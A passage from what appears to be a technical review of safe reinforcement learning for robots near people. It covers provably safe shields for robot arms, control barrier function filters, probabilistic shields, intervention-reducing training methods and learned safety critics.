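A program finds the dangerous states by working backwards. It marks the unsafe states, then adds every state where, whatever the robot does, the opponent can respond in a way that leads to a marked state. It repeats this until there are no more states to add. The unmarked states form the *winning region*, and the shield permits any action certain to keep the robot inside it. In the review's example, a delivery drone flies between buildings on a grid. From one cell it can fly north or east, but either way the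 wind can push it into a wall, so that cell is dangerous even before the drone hits anything.

A shield that enforces the rule "never touch the person" on a robot arm cannot permit any action. The arm is fixed to a table, and a person can always walk up and put her hand on it, so every state is dangerous. According to the review, no shield exists where there is no safe action, and the practical answer is to relax the requirement. For an arm, a natural relaxation is that it must be still before anyone can touch it. An arm that starts from rest can always follow this rule if it brakes early enough.

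In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) built this rule, a form of speed and separation monitoring, into a shield for robot arms. They describe their system as the first provably safe control of a robot arm with deep RL (RL that uses neural networks) in human environments.

Computing a winning region in advance was impractical because the arm has too many possible states. The state of a six-joint arm includes six angles and six speeds, and dividing each into only ten steps gives a trillion (10¹²) combinations, even before the person is added to the model. According to the review, current shielding methods can handle billions of states. The arm's shield instead calculates a fraction of a second ahead and repeats the calculation as the robot moves. Part of its code comes from SaRA, the same research group's open-source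 tool for computing reachable sets, which are the positions a person or robot could occupy within a given time.

### An intended motion and a way to stop

The policy chooses a target angle for each joint five times a second, up to 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) from the joint's current position. The shield runs 250 times a second, so it makes 50 checks for every decision by the policy. This lets the policy plan a route around the person more slowly while the shield reacts to sudden movements. A check takes half a millisecond on average on a laptop, well within the 4 milliseconds available.

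Each check covers two pieces of motion. The *intended trajectory* leads towards the policy's target with gentle acceleration. The *failsafe trajectory* brings the arm to a complete stop, using the hardest braking that the manufacturer allows. At each step, the system does the following:

1. It takes the next 4 milliseconds of the intended trajectory and attaches a failsafe trajectory to the end.
2. It computes the space that the arm would sweep through during both pieces, and the space that the person could reach in the same time.
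3. If the two spaces do not overlap, the arm carries out the 4 milliseconds of intended motion.
4. If they overlap, the arm follows the failsafe trajectory that passed the previous check.

If the person withdraws her hand, a later check may succeed, and the arm then returns to its intended motion even if it has not finished braking. The failsafe trajectory follows the same path as the intended trajectory and changes only the speed, so the planner does not have to search for an escape route every 4 milliseconds.

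The safety proof is an induction, an argument that starts from one safe moment and shows that each safe moment leads to another. The robot starts at rest, which is safe by definition. Suppose that at some later step it has a failsafe trajectory that has passed the check. If the next check succeeds, the robot moves on for 4 milliseconds and then has a new failsafe trajectory. If the check fails, the robot follows the old one, which is still valid because the earlier check covered everywhere the person could go until the arm was at rest. In both cases the robot keeps a verified way to stop, so the same argument applies to every later step.

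The guarantee does not depend on how well the policy is trained, so it also covers a policy that picks targets at random, as this one did for its first 5,000 decisions.

### How far a hand can move while the arm brakes

To compare the two spaces quickly, the shield encloses the person's body parts and the robot's moving links in *capsules*, which are cylinders with a half-sphere at each end. Two capsules overlap when the shortest distance between their centre lines is less than the sum of their radii, which a computer can test with a few lines of arithmetic.

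The person's capsules grow with the time that the arm needs to stop. The shield's model allows every joint of her body to move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. In the simulations, the arm's joints turn at up to 2 radians per second and brake at 10 radians per second squared. Braking from full speed therefore takes about

t = 2 / 10 = 0.2 seconds

and in that time a hand can cover

2 × 0.2 = 0.4 metres

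The real figure is a little higher because a motor cannot apply its full braking force instantly. Thumm and Althoff limit how fast the deceleration may change to 400 radians per second cubed. This adds about 0.025 seconds, during which the hand moves another 5 centimetres.

The arm also keeps moving while it brakes. A joint that slows steadily from 2 radians per second turns a little over 0.2 radians before it stops. A gripper 0.7 metres from that joint travels about 16 centimetres in that time. If the hand and gripper are moving straight towards each other, the arm therefore has to start braking when they are about 60 centimetres apart, plus the thickness of the hand and any measurement error. The distance can be greater if several joints turn at once.

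At half the speed, braking takes about 0.125 seconds, during which the hand covers 25 centimetres, and the gripper stops in about a quarter of the distance it needed before. A slow arm can therefore work much closer to a person than a fast one. The shield allows this automatically, because slow motions pass checks that fast ones fail. It also takes direction into account, so an arm already moving away from the person can often continue.

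### Two simulated experiments

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation, with a six-joint arm on a desk and an animated person working there. The policory received the arm's joint angles and speeds, its goal, the gripper's position, and the positions of the person's wrists and head relative to the gripper. It lost one point for each decision until the arm reached the goal. An untrained arm rarely reaches a goal by luck, so the training program also used hindsight experience replay, which stores extra copies of each attempt with the goal changed to a position the arm did reach. Training ran for 6,000 episodes, each with at most 100 decisions, or 20 seconds.

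In one experiment, the robot had to move its arm into a random position, which the person sometimes blocked. The moving arm never hit the person with the shield, but did so in about 20 per cent of episodes without it, or some 1,200 times over the training run. By the end of training, the arm reached its goal in about 65 per cent of episodes with or without the shield, although it learned slightly faster without it.

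The shielded arm failed mostly by running out of time. This happened in about 25 per cent of episodes, and the researchers found that the person had usually blocked the way to the goal. In the other failed episodes, 10 per cent of the total, the person walked into the arm while it was standing still, which ended the episode.

In the other experiment, the person was on the shortest path, so the arm had to go around her or wait for her to leave. The unshielded arm hit her in almost every episode during the first half of training. Later it still hit her in about 25 per cent of episodes, and it never learned to reach the goal. The shielded arm had no such collisions and learned to move around her.

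The shield probably helped here by keeping episodes going. A collision ended the episode, so an unshielded arm that took the direct route rarely reached the space beyond the person. A shielded arm stopped in front of her and could try something else. The review reports more generally that a shielded learner often needs fewer samples because it gathers more of its experience in safe states. It also reports that a restrictive shield can keep the learner from exploring enough to find the best policy.

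The unshielded arm may also have been a weak baseline. It lost a point for each decision, and a collision ended the episode, so hitting the person early could lose fewer points in total than making 100 decisions without success. Thumm and Althoff tried a large penalty for collisions, and let the policy decide 50 or 250 times a second instead of five. They report that none of these changes improved training, but they leave out the results. The experiment shows that this learner could not solve the task without a shield, but a better unshielded learner might have done so.

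#### One recording of one person

The animated person's movements came from a single clip in Carnegie Mellon University's public motion-capture collection, in which someone walks up to a table and turns a wrench. For each episode, the simulator shifted the starting position by up to 20 centimetres in each direction and the starting time by up to a second. Thumm and Althoff considered this motion varied enough to validate their concept, and planned to use a more complex set of motions and real robots next.

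The clip affects the success rates more than the guarantee. The policy could learn this person's routine, including roughly when she leaves the table, and someone who works in a different order might block the arm far more often. The recorded person also doesn't react to the arm, for example by leaning back when it approaches or reaching past it once it has stopped.

The shield, by contrast, does not use the recording to predict anything, so its protection should carry over to other movements within the speed limit. For the same reason, an episode without a collision mainly confirms that the software does what the proof describes. The experiment could test the speed limit only if the person exceeded it, which is unlikely while turning a wrench.

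### What the proof takes for granted

The limit of 2 metres per second comes from ISO 13855, a standard for positioning safeguards according to how fast people approach a machine. This is about the speed of a slow jog, and most movements at a workbench are slower. A hand that shoots out to catch a falling cup may be faster. At 3 metres per second, it covers 60 centimetres in 0.2 seconds, which is 20 centimetres more than the shield allows for. The arm would probably have started braking before the hand hit it, so the impact would be weaker than without a shield, but the proof no longer rules it out. Engineers could raise the limit to 3 metres per second, but this would make the safety margin 50% larger around everyone, including people who move slowly.

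The proof also requires the position of every joint in the person's body, within a known error. If the sensors can be wrong by 3 centimetres, the designers simply make each capsule 3 centimetres larger. They add another 20 centimetres for each tenth of a second between a movement and its measurement. During short gaps in the data, the shield could keep enlarging the last known capsule until a new measurement arrives.

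The main difficulty is errors without a known limit. If a crate hides a person's forearm from the sensors, or the sensors misclassify the arm as part of the robot, the shield checks the wrong space and finds no overlap. This could not happen in the experiments because the person was an animation whose position came directly from the simulator. Thumm and Althoff suggest a motion-capture system for real use. They note that simpler sensors such as light curtains, which detect only that something has crossed a line, would also work but would make the robot more cautious.

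Thumm and Althoff also assume that the arm follows its planned trajectory exactly. A real arm can lag or overshoot, especially when holding a heavy object, and so leave the capsules that the shield has checked. They refer to an earlier method from their group that allows for such deviations, but they did not include it here. This assumption is less serious than the one about sensing, because that method exists and engineers can measure how far an arm strays from its path before anyone stands next to it.

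Finally, contact with a stationary arm counts as safe under the guarantee, which is how 10 per cent of episodes could end in a collision without a violation. That figure may be too high, because a real person would probably see the arm and avoid it. But the guarantee doesn't account for what the gripper is holding, such as a blade that could cut someone even when the arm is still.

### Cameras instead of motion capture

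Two papers from 2026 show how far engineers have come in replacing the simulator's perfect knowledge of where things are. Both use a *control barrier function* (CBF), a function h of the state that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. A filter allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. In the simplest case, h is the gap between robot and obstacle beyond some minimum clearance. With α equal to 1 per second, a gap of 1 metre may shrink by at most 1 metre per second, and a gap of 10 centimetres by at most 10 centimetres per second. At zero, it may not shrink at all. If the policy's action breaks this condition, the filter looks for the nearest action that satisfies it. The robot therefore slows down or turns away gradually instead of braking at the last moment.

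Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators*, apply a safety filter to the whole surface of a seven-joint arm. They place 30 points on the arm so that every part of its surface is within 10 centimetres of a point, and they enlarge every obstacle by the same distance. As long as no point enters an enlarged obstacle, no part of the arm can touch the real one. The filter updates its map of the obstacles and its barrier function about 100 times a second, and it can make the arm dodge as well as stop.

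The proof again depends on knowing where the obstacles are. The moving obstacle in the tests was a second robot arm with a ball attached, and the system located it using that arm's joint sensors. In some runs a person pushed the second arm around by hand, but the filter was avoiding the arm, not the person. Wilkinson and colleagues leave maps built from live 3D sensing to future work. They also note that the method works only up to a certain obstacle speed, and that no command can move the controlled arm's base out of the way.

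In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) train a safety filter that runs on a small wheeled robot and uses only an ordinary colour camera and the robot's own speed. In simulation, a "teacher" filter with access to exact positions corrects the actions of several navigation policies. A neural network, the "student", learns to reproduce those corrections from the three most recent camera images. The teacher corrects only for obstacles that appeared in those images, because the student could not learn to avoid obstacles it had no way of detecting.

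A person who has just left the camera's view may have changed speed or direction, so the teacher adds a safety margin for outdated estimates. In simulation, the student hit the person in 10.8 per cent of trials with this margin, 15.3 per cent without it, and 21.6 per cent with no filter at all.

The teacher itself hit the person in 7.3 per cent of trials, so most of the student's collisions with people would probably remain even if it copied the teacher perfectly. Yoo and colleagues also tested two earlier filters that received the person's true position but ignored her movement. By their figures, the robot hit her in about 19 per cent of trials on average with one filter and 20 per cent with the other, hardly better than with no filter. For a filter used near people, an estimate of their velocity seems to matter at least as much as their accurate position.

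The team then tested the robot in three real places with five people who had not appeared in the training data. These were real participants, which is rare in this field. Added up over three navigation policies, the results are as follows:

| Outcome of real trials | No filter (90 trials) | Camera-only filter (90 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 37 | 62 |
| Hit a person | 29 | 10 |
| Hit a fixed obstacle | 22 | 9 |
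| Ran out of time | 2 | 9 |

The filter prevented about two-thirds of the collisions with people and let the robot finish more trips. But the robot still hit someone in one out of every nine trials. The filter reduced collisions less for the policy trained with RL, which hit a person in 10 of 30 trials without the filter and in 6 of 30 with it.

Yoo and colleagues do not claim a guarantee, and they describe the margin for uncertain movement as a precaution without a probabilistic bound. They trained a separate filter for each place, using a photorealistic simulation of it, and leave a filter for unfamiliar surroundings to future work. Their collision rates do not transfer directly to an arm surrounded by fixed cameras, because they used a floor robot with one forward-facing camera. The rates do show that a good deal of the risk still lies in the measurement step, which Thumm and Althoff take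 as given in their proof.

### Worst-case guarantees and acceptable risk

Thumm and Althoff defend worst-case guarantees by arguing that even a very low chance of collision is often unacceptable when people are involved. Such guarantees also avoid the need to estimate what people are likely to do. To use probabilities, designers would have to estimate how often a worker suddenly reaches across the table, and do so again for each new worker and task. A limit on how fast people can move is much easier to justify. The guarantee then covers anyone who stays within that limit, including someone who is careless or deliberately trying to get hit.

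A probabilistic shield allows an action if the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps stays below a threshold. This helps when planning for the worst case is not useful. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues give the example of sensors, which fail rarely but with serious consequences. A model in which sensors never fail is too optimistic, but if the model lets them fail at every moment, no action is safe and the robot cannot move.

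In the review's demonstration, a drone had to deliver a package between buildings while the wind had a 5 per cent chance of blowing it off course at each step. A shield that allowed no risk sent it the long way round. Shields with thresholds of 3 and 5 per cent let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls. With these shields, the drone learned faster and collected more reward than with the zero-risk shield or no shield.

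A threshold of this kind does not necessarily limit the total risk. When the shield judges an action, it calculates the risk as if the robot will behave as safely as possible afterwards. Suppose the threshold is 1 per cent over the next 20 steps, and one tempting action carries a risk of 0.5 per cent. The shield allows it, because the robot could avoid all further risk from then on. At the next step the same reasoning applies, and the shield allows it again. After 20 such actions, the total risk is

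1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.095

or 9.5 per cent. The review acknowledges this weakness. Its authors accept it because the stricter alternatives are hard to compute or can end up blocking every action even when a safe policy exists.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a running risk budget. The robot begins with the full 1 per cent, and each risky action uses up some of it. In the example, the first risky action leaves about 0.5 per cent and the second leaves almost nothing, so the shield blocks the third.

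Their shield also works when nobody knows the true probabilities. It estimates them from samples, puts a confidence interval around each estimate, and plans for the worst values inside those intervals. If an action has led to no failures in 10 trials, a 95 per cent interval of the kind they use still allows a failure rate of up to 31 per cent. That limit falls to 3.6 per cent after 100 trials without failure and 0.37 per cent after 1,000. With few samples the shield is therefore very cautious, and sometimes no shield can meet the safety target. In the team's tests, a simpler shield that treated its estimates as exact often earned more reward but frequently missed the target when samples were scarce. The tests used a media-streaming problem, a grid world and the game Pacman.

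*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) offers a probabilistic safety guarantee for real robot arms working among stationary objects. The system samples about a thousand arm positions close to the current one and checks each for collisions in a simulator. It then cuts away the parts of that region where collisions occur until there is 99.5 per cent confidence that no more than 2 per cent of the remaining region is unsafe. If the policy's action points towards the edge of this region, the system shortens the movement but keeps its direction. In all 25 real runs without the system, the arm hit an obstacle that had been absent from its training, but it hit nothing in 25 runs with the system.

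The guarantee covers the region as a whole, so the 2 per cent figure applies to an individual movement only if the policy is equally likely to pick any point in the region. Beaudin and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable and note that collisions were rarer than expected from that figure, but they call for more tests. They also found that simply stopping the arm is a poor fallback in a cluttered space, because the arm got stuck near obstacles and completed fewer tasks than when the fallback moved it back towards open space. They leave moving obstacles, including people, to future work.

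For robots near people, it would be sensible to use worst-case limits for the person's movement and probabilities for the equipment. Engineers can test a camera or a brake thousands of times without risk to anyone. But they would need about 37,000 trials without a failure to show, by the sampling method above, that an action near a person causes harm less than once in 10,000 times. That many trials with real people would expose them to the risk the engineers are trying to measure, and simulator trials measure only how often the robot harms simulated people.

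## Training behind a shield: handovers, joint lifting and the cost of interventions

The shielded arm in Thumm and Althoff's experiments only had to reach a point while a person worked nearby. In a handover or a shared lift, the robot has to come close at the right moment, and the person cannot carry on until it does. A shield may keep such a robot from hitting anyone but leave it unable to do its job. In *Human-Robot Gym*, Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2024) tested how much RL can achieve under these conditions, using simulated tasks where a shield checks every motion.

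### Eight tasks with a recorded partner

Human-Robot Gym is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing learning methods. In the reaching and pick-and-place tasks, the robot and the person only share a space. In the other six, they work together, for example to lift an object or pass it from one to the other.

| Task | Shield mode | Recordings of people | Result with RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Stop before contact | 12 | Solved |
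| Pick-and-place | Stop before contact | 12 | Solved |
| Object inspection | Stop before contact | 8 | Not evaluated |
| Collaborative lifting | Stop before contact | 9 | Partly solved |
| Robot-to-human handover | Slow contact | 15 | Partly solved |
| Human-to-robot handover | Slow contact | 11 | Not solved |
| Collaborative hammering | Stop before contact | 11 | Not evaluated |
| Collaborative stacking | Stop before contact | 8 | Not solved |

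The simulated person replays motion-capture recordings. The earlier shield experiment used one clip from a public collection, but Thumm and colleagues use recordings made for these tasks, with the relevant objects in the scene. For each episode, the simulator picks one of the task's recordings at random and slightly shifts the person's starting position and orientation.

A recording has its own timing, which causes trouble in a handover. The recorded person may have held out her hand for two seconds before someone gave her the object, while a robot that is still learning may take twenty seconds or never get there. If the simulator froze the recording, she would stand like a statue, and if it looped the last two seconds, her hand would jump at the end of each loop. Thumm and colleagues instead mark a waiting phase in the recording and let the replay clock drift back and forth:

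replay time = t_I + Σ vᵢ sin(ωᵢ (t − t_I))

Here t is the current time and t_I is the time at which the waiting phase begins. Each wave i has an amplitude vᵢ and a frequency ωᵢ, and the simulator draws new values for every episode. With a single wave that has an amplitude of half a second and a period of four seconds, the recording runs half a second forward, returns to where it started, and continues half a second backward, never faster than about 80 per cent of its original speed. This makes the person sway a little, as people do when they wait. The recording moves on once the robot has completed its part, and the person responds to nothing else the robot does.

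Both handovers need contact, so for these tasks the shield slows the arm to 5 millimetres per second before any contact can occur, instead of stopping it. The arm may still move at full speed when no contact is possible. In the collision model of ISO/TS 15066, the illustrative arm that reached 150 newtons at half a metre per second would exert 1.5 newtons at 5 millimetres per second, roughly the weight of an apple. The model does not cover clamping. At the reduced speed, the arm needs ten seconds to cover 5 centimetres, so a handover will go smoothly only if the person's hand covers most of the remaining distance.

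### Which tasks the agents could learn

Thumm and colleagues evaluated six of the eight tasks on a simulated Schunk arm. They compared four learning agents and trained each five times, with different random seeds. The simplest agent used soft actor-critic, a standard RL algorithm that keeps the policy partly random so it continues to explore.

The other three agents also drew on an expert, a controller the researchers had written by hand for each task. One agent started its episodes at random points along the expert's attempts, for instance with the object already in the gripper. Another started the same way and also earned extra reward for staying close to the states the expert had passed through. The last earned extra reward for choosing actions close to those the expert would have chosen.

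The agents solved reaching and pick-and-place. In pick-and-place, the agent with the action-based reward succeeded in nearly all attempts and outperformed its expert. The agents could still improve at collaborative lifting and the robot-to-human handover, and none learned the human-to-robot handover or collaborative stacking.

The expert helped most where the reward was sparse, meaning that the agent earned it only by completing the task. A robot that moves at random rarely completes a handover, and even when it does, the reward comes late because the benchmark allows time for the person to approve the result. In reaching and lifting, the reward rose steadily as the robot did better, and the expert added little. The action-based reward needs an expert that can supply an action for every situation during training, and an engineer who can write such an expert for a difficult handover may not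 need RL.

The two handover tasks share a shield mode, a sparse and delayed reward, and a person whose movements Thumm and colleagues rate as hard to deal with. The main difference in their ratings is manipulation, rated medium when the robot gives and hard when it receives. A receiving robot has to close its gripper around an object that a moving hand is still holding. The failure in that task probably has more to do with grasping than with the speed limit.

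The experiments don't show how much of the failure comes from the task and how much from the shield's interruptions, because every agent trained and ran behind the shield. Separating the two would require testing an unshielded agent on the same handover.

### Nine recordings of a shared lift

A robot that trains on a handful of recordings might memorise them. Thumm and colleagues tested for this on the collaborative lifting task, which depends heavily on the person's movement. They split its nine recordings into seven for training and two for testing, repeated this with five different splits, and trained agents from five random seeds on each split. Average reward and success rate were only slightly lower on the unseen recordings, and the difference in reward was within statistical uncertainty. They concluded that memorisation is not a significant problem in their benchmark.

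The result rules out the crudest failure, in which the robot replays a fixed sequence of movements that fits seven recordings and no others. It is weaker evidence about people in general. Even if the nine recordings were a random sample of all the ways people lift things, and an agent coped with every one, up to 28 per cent of lifts could still be of a kind it cannot handle, at 95 per cent confidence. The sample was not random, since all nine recordings show people performing a task that the researchers had designed for their simulator.

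The recordings also leave out how people respond to each other when they lift something together. Two people carrying a table feel each other's movements through it, and if one pulls, the other gives way, resists or lets go. A recorded person follows the same path whatever the robot does to the object, so an agent can do equally well on seen and unseen recordings without ever having worked with a partner who adjusts to it.

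### Why a trained policy keeps triggering the shield

Whenever a shield intervenes, the arm's motion differs from the action the policy chose. The review of shielding recommends crediting the reward to the substituted action, which is straightforward when a shield replaces one whole action with another. But the shield in Human-Robot Gym runs 25 checks during each action, so the arm may follow the policy's action for half of its duration and then brake. The resulting motion may not match any action the policy could have chosen.

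Even with perfect records, training may not correct the policy's unsafe commands. Suppose the gripper can safely move 5 centimetres closer to the person's hand, and a filter shortens any longer movement to that distance. Commands of 6, 15 and 40 centimetres then all produce the same motion and earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this *action aliasing*. If 5 centimetres is the best movement available at that moment, a fully trained policy may keep commanding 40 centimetres indefinitely.

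Engineers can treat the filter as part of the environment, in which case the critic learns from experience that all these orders have the same value. They can also build it into the policy as a final layer and compute how a small change in the order would change the executed action. Let n be a vector of length 1 at right angles to the boundary of the safe region. For an order beyond a flat boundary, the derivative of the projected action is

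I − n nᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying any change in the order by this matrix removes the part along n, the only direction that leads back towards the safe region. Training can then adjust where along the boundary the action lands, but not how far beyond it the policy aims.

A policy that relies on the safety filter can cause problems once the robot is in use. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) point out in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that sudden braking can be uncomfortable for people and hard on the machine, and that a robot may need considerable time to recover from a full stop. Such a policy also offers no protection of its own if a sensor fails and the filter lets an unsafe command through.

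A theoretical result seems to contradict these worries. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently permissive filter does not reduce the performance that a policy eventually reaches. An ideal filter leaves every safe action alone, so the best safe policy never triggers it and earns as much reward with the filter as without. No other policy can earn more behind the filter, because everything the robot executes there is safe. They recommend training and running the policy with the most permissive safety filter available.

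Their theorem is compatible with action aliasing. It concerns the reward for the actions the robot executes, so a policy that triggers the filter at every step can still be optimal if the corrected actions are the right ones. It also describes the limit of unlimited training, whereas an engineer has to stop after perhaps a million steps. It compares the learned policy only with other safe policies, so the comparison leaves out the time an arm loses by waiting in case a person lunges when nobody does.

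### Changing the action before the arm has to brake

The usual remedy is to reduce the policy's reward for each intervention. A fixed penalty only partly solves the problem, because a command of 6 centimetres incurs the same penalty as one of 40 if both trigger an intervention. Random exploration will sometimes produce a command that avoids the penalty if the policy already aims near the boundary, but it may never do so if the policy aims far beyond it.

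Thumm, Pelat and Althoff tried several penalties for interventions in Safety Gym's button-pressing task. A penalty of 0.01 points did not change the number of interventions. At 0.1 points, the robot put avoiding interventions above everything else, and its performance on the task collapsed. The researchers proposed two methods that do not depend on finding a value in between.

Both methods keep the shield, which checks only the next small piece of motion, and add a longer check at the start of each action. The longer check covers the whole action and the braking after it. If it passes, the shield should not need to intervene before the policy's next decision.

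This check is much stricter than the shield's. If an action lasts 0.2 seconds, braking takes another 0.2 seconds and a hand can move at 2 metres per second, the check has to allow for 80 centimetres of hand movement, while the shield has to allow for only a little over 40. A shield this strict would hardly let the arm move near anyone. But failing this check only makes the system look for a different action, because the shield still guarantees safety.

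In *proactive replacement*, the system draws random actions, checks each in the same way, and uses the first one that passes. If none passes within a set number of attempts, the robot performs a neutral action, such as staying where it is.

*Proactive projection* tries to keep some of the policy's intention. The system draws a straight line from the gripper's current position p₀ to its predicted position p_V at the end of the checked motion:

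g(α) = p₀ + α (p_V − p₀)

The system then looks for the largest α between 0 and 1 for which the path up to g(α) stays clear of everywhere the person could be, with a margin for the size of the gripper. If the line is 20 centimetres long and the person could reach the last 8 centimetres, α is 0.6 and the gripper aims for a point 12 centimetres away. If the gripper is already somewhere the person could reach, it heads for the nearest point outside. The system checks the new motion, shortens it further if necessary, and uses the neutral action if nothing works.

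#### Fewer emergency stops

In Safety Gym, projection greatly reduced the number of failsafe interventions and lowered the reward only slightly. Replacement helped less, because the random search often found no action that passed. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff also tested a Lagrangian method with a limit on interventions, which earned less reward than projection. They gave the shield the exact positions of all obstacles, while the policy received only simulated laser readings.

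The test with a person used a simulated six-joint arm that had to move its gripper to a target while a recorded person moved around nearby. The policy received only the direction and distance to the target and the gripper's distance from the person's head. With the shield alone, the arm needed a failsafe intervention in 2.5 per cent of its steps on average, and in up to 7.5 per cent early in training. Replacement and projection each reduced the average to about 0.25 per cent, or one emergency stop instead of ten in an episode that runs to its limit of 400 steps. Replacement had no effect on reward, and projection reduced it slightly. Even after extensive tuning, the Lagrangian method did not produce a policy that both performed well and triggered the shield less often.

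Replacement did better here than in Safety Gym, perhaps because an arm that can move in three dimensions has more ways around a person than a robot has on a crowded floor. A random detour may also do little harm when the task is to reach a point. It would do more harm in a handover, where a random movement could take the object away from the person waiting for it.

The tenfold reduction applies only to emergency stops. It doesn't include replaced or shortened actions, although these interventions also override the policy. A person beside the arm would probably prefer these gentler interventions, since an early change of direction is easier to tolerate than sudden braking. But the result doesn't show that the policy itself has learned to keep the arm away from people.

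The team also ran the trained policies on a real Schunk arm in a human environment. They report that the shielded arm consistently completed its task, and that both methods let it move away from the person, with smoother motion and fewer interventions. Their evidence is a video, and they give no success rates or intervention counts from the real runs. Human-Robot Gym cites this deployment as support for its benchmark's practical value, but the deployment involved only a reaching task, the easiest of the eight.

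### Three carriers and one load

Emergency stops are more awkward when the robot is helping to carry a table. *SAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which three carriers move a shared load through gates, corridors and a maze. If a filter changes one carrier's step, the load moves differently, and the other two have to adjust.

Each carrier has its own policy, which chooses a command consisting of a small forward or sideways movement and a turn. The policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on what the carrier observes that ends in a simple formula for the movement, so engineers can trace how it chose each command. A filter based on control barrier functions then adjusts all three commands together, changing them as little as possible to satisfy its safety conditions. If a person replaces one carrier, the filter treats that person's measured movement as fixed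 and adjusts only the robots' commands.

Li and colleagues tested five versions in nine simulated scenarios. No person took part in these tests, since all three carriers followed learned policies.

| Version | Success | Steps with a collision, per 1,000 | Load dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 67.3% | 127.5 | 16.0% |
| Filter alone | 59.3% | 1.9 | 37.4% |
| Filter and coordinated updates | 66.9% | 1.4 | 27.7% |
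| Filter and soft correction in training | 67.7% | 1.4 | 25.6% |
| SAGE (filter with both) | 71.0% | 0.5 | 20.8% |

The filter on its own removed 98.5 per cent of the collision steps, but it lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points and more than doubled the share of dropped loads. SAGE made up the loss in success rate and reduced collisions further. Its advantage in success rate over the version without a filter is less certain, because the two rates vary enough between runs to overlap. SAGE did better in six of the nine scenarios and worse in three. In one of those three, the "needle gate", it succeeded in 58.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 68.7 per cent without a filter.

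The dropped loads deserve as much attention as the collisions. A robot that avoids the door frame but lets go of a heavy table is not safe for the person holding the table's third side. Even with SAGE, the carriers dropped the load more often than they did with no filter.

#### A softer filter for training

SAGE deals with action aliasing by using two filters. The exact filter always decides what the robots execute. During training, a softer one first corrects the policies' orders. For an order a, it finds the action ã that minimises

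½ ‖ã − a‖² + (κ/2) Σ max(0, cⱼ − Cⱼã)²

The first term keeps the correction small. The second penalizes, with weight κ, each safety condition Cⱼã ≥ cⱼ that the action breaks. For a single condition, scaled so that Cⱼ has length 1, the filter divides the violation by 1 + κ.

If the gripper may move only 5 centimetres and κ is 4, the soft filter reduces an order that is 10 centimetres over the limit to 2 centimetres over, and one that is 12 centimetres over to 2.4. An exact filter would give the same result for both. Because the soft filter preserves some of the difference, training can adjust the policy away from the worse order. Li and colleagues raise κ during training, so the soft filter gradually approaches the exact one.

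SAGE's other component coordinates the learning of the three policies. Each carrier normally improves its own policy as if its partners' behaviour were fixed, and three such improvements may not improve the team's performance. SAGE calculates a separate team update from the joint behaviour of all three carriers. It then changes the individual updates by the smallest amount that should bring them closer to the team update at a set rate.

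With the soft filter, the share of orders that broke a safety condition fell from 24.2 to 12.4 per cent in the main comparison. Li and colleagues also tested the final policies without the soft filter. In that test the share fell only from 29 to 21 per cent, and the average size of the exact filter's correction fell from 0.21 to 0.13. They call this partial internalisation. The trained policies still needed the exact filter to catch the remaining violations.

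#### Why some collisions remained

The filter's guarantee covers only the predicted motion. At each step, the filter uses a simplified model to calculate where the carriers and load will be one step later, and selects actions that are safe according to that model. If a carrier slips or the load swings further than predicted, a collision can still occur. Engineers can add a safety margin if they know the largest possible error, but without that bound, Li and colleagues make no guarantee about the real motion.

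The filter also works only if at least one combination of actions satisfies every condition. In a narrow corridor, one carrier may have to move left to clear a wall while another has to move right, and the shared load may allow neither. The mathematical problem then has no solution, and the guarantee no longer holds. Thumm and Althoff's shield avoids this problem by always keeping a verified way to stop. This is easier for an arm bolted to a table than for three moving carriers, who could drop the load if one stopped abruptly.

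The measure counts steps in which a collision occurs, so one long scrape along a wall can count for more than several short, hard impacts. The 0.5 in SAGE's row means one such step in 2,000. The measure does not record how hard the carriers hit something or what they hit.

People took part only in the hardware trials. Two Unitree G1 humanoid robots and a human partner carried loads, including an octagonal table, through confined passages. In one set of trials, the partner held the long side of a board on the way out and a short end on the way back, with four runs recorded in each arrangement. The smallest clearance from an obstacle was a little over 9 centimetres, and the board stayed within about 2 degrees of level for 95 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues present these runs as evidence that the system is feasible on real robots. They did not repeat the comparison of the five versions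 with a person, so they did not measure how the filter affects a human carrier.

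## Learned safety critics: SQRL and Recovery RL

The shield on Thumm and Althoff's arm and the filter in SAGE both use equations to predict what will happen next. For many tasks, nobody can write such equations. When a robot pulls one block out of a pile, friction and hidden points of contact determine whether the other blocks fall, and a camera image shows neither. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) notes that when a robot works from images, it is often impossible to specify its dynamics and safety constraints exactly.

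A failure is much easier to recognise once it has happened. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of a robot that has fallen over or dropped an object. Engineers can label those moments without knowing which joint angles and speeds led to them. A safety critic learns from these labels to estimate how likely an action is to end in failure.

For an arm beside a person, the labels could come from a contact sensor. The critic might then learn patterns that a shield doesn't use, such as that someone bent over a box rarely reaches across the table, and so let the arm work closer to that person. But the critic's estimate may be wrong, so the engineers lose the shield's guarantee.

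### A collision three steps away

Recovery RL calculates risk with a recursion that it takes over from SQRL, the method in *Learning to be Safe*:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if state s is a violation, such as contact with a person, and 0 otherwise. The next state is s′, and a′ is the action the policy takes there. The discount factor γ is separate from the one for rewards. The factor (1 − c) ends the calculation at the first violation, where the episode also ends, so Q cannot exceed 1.

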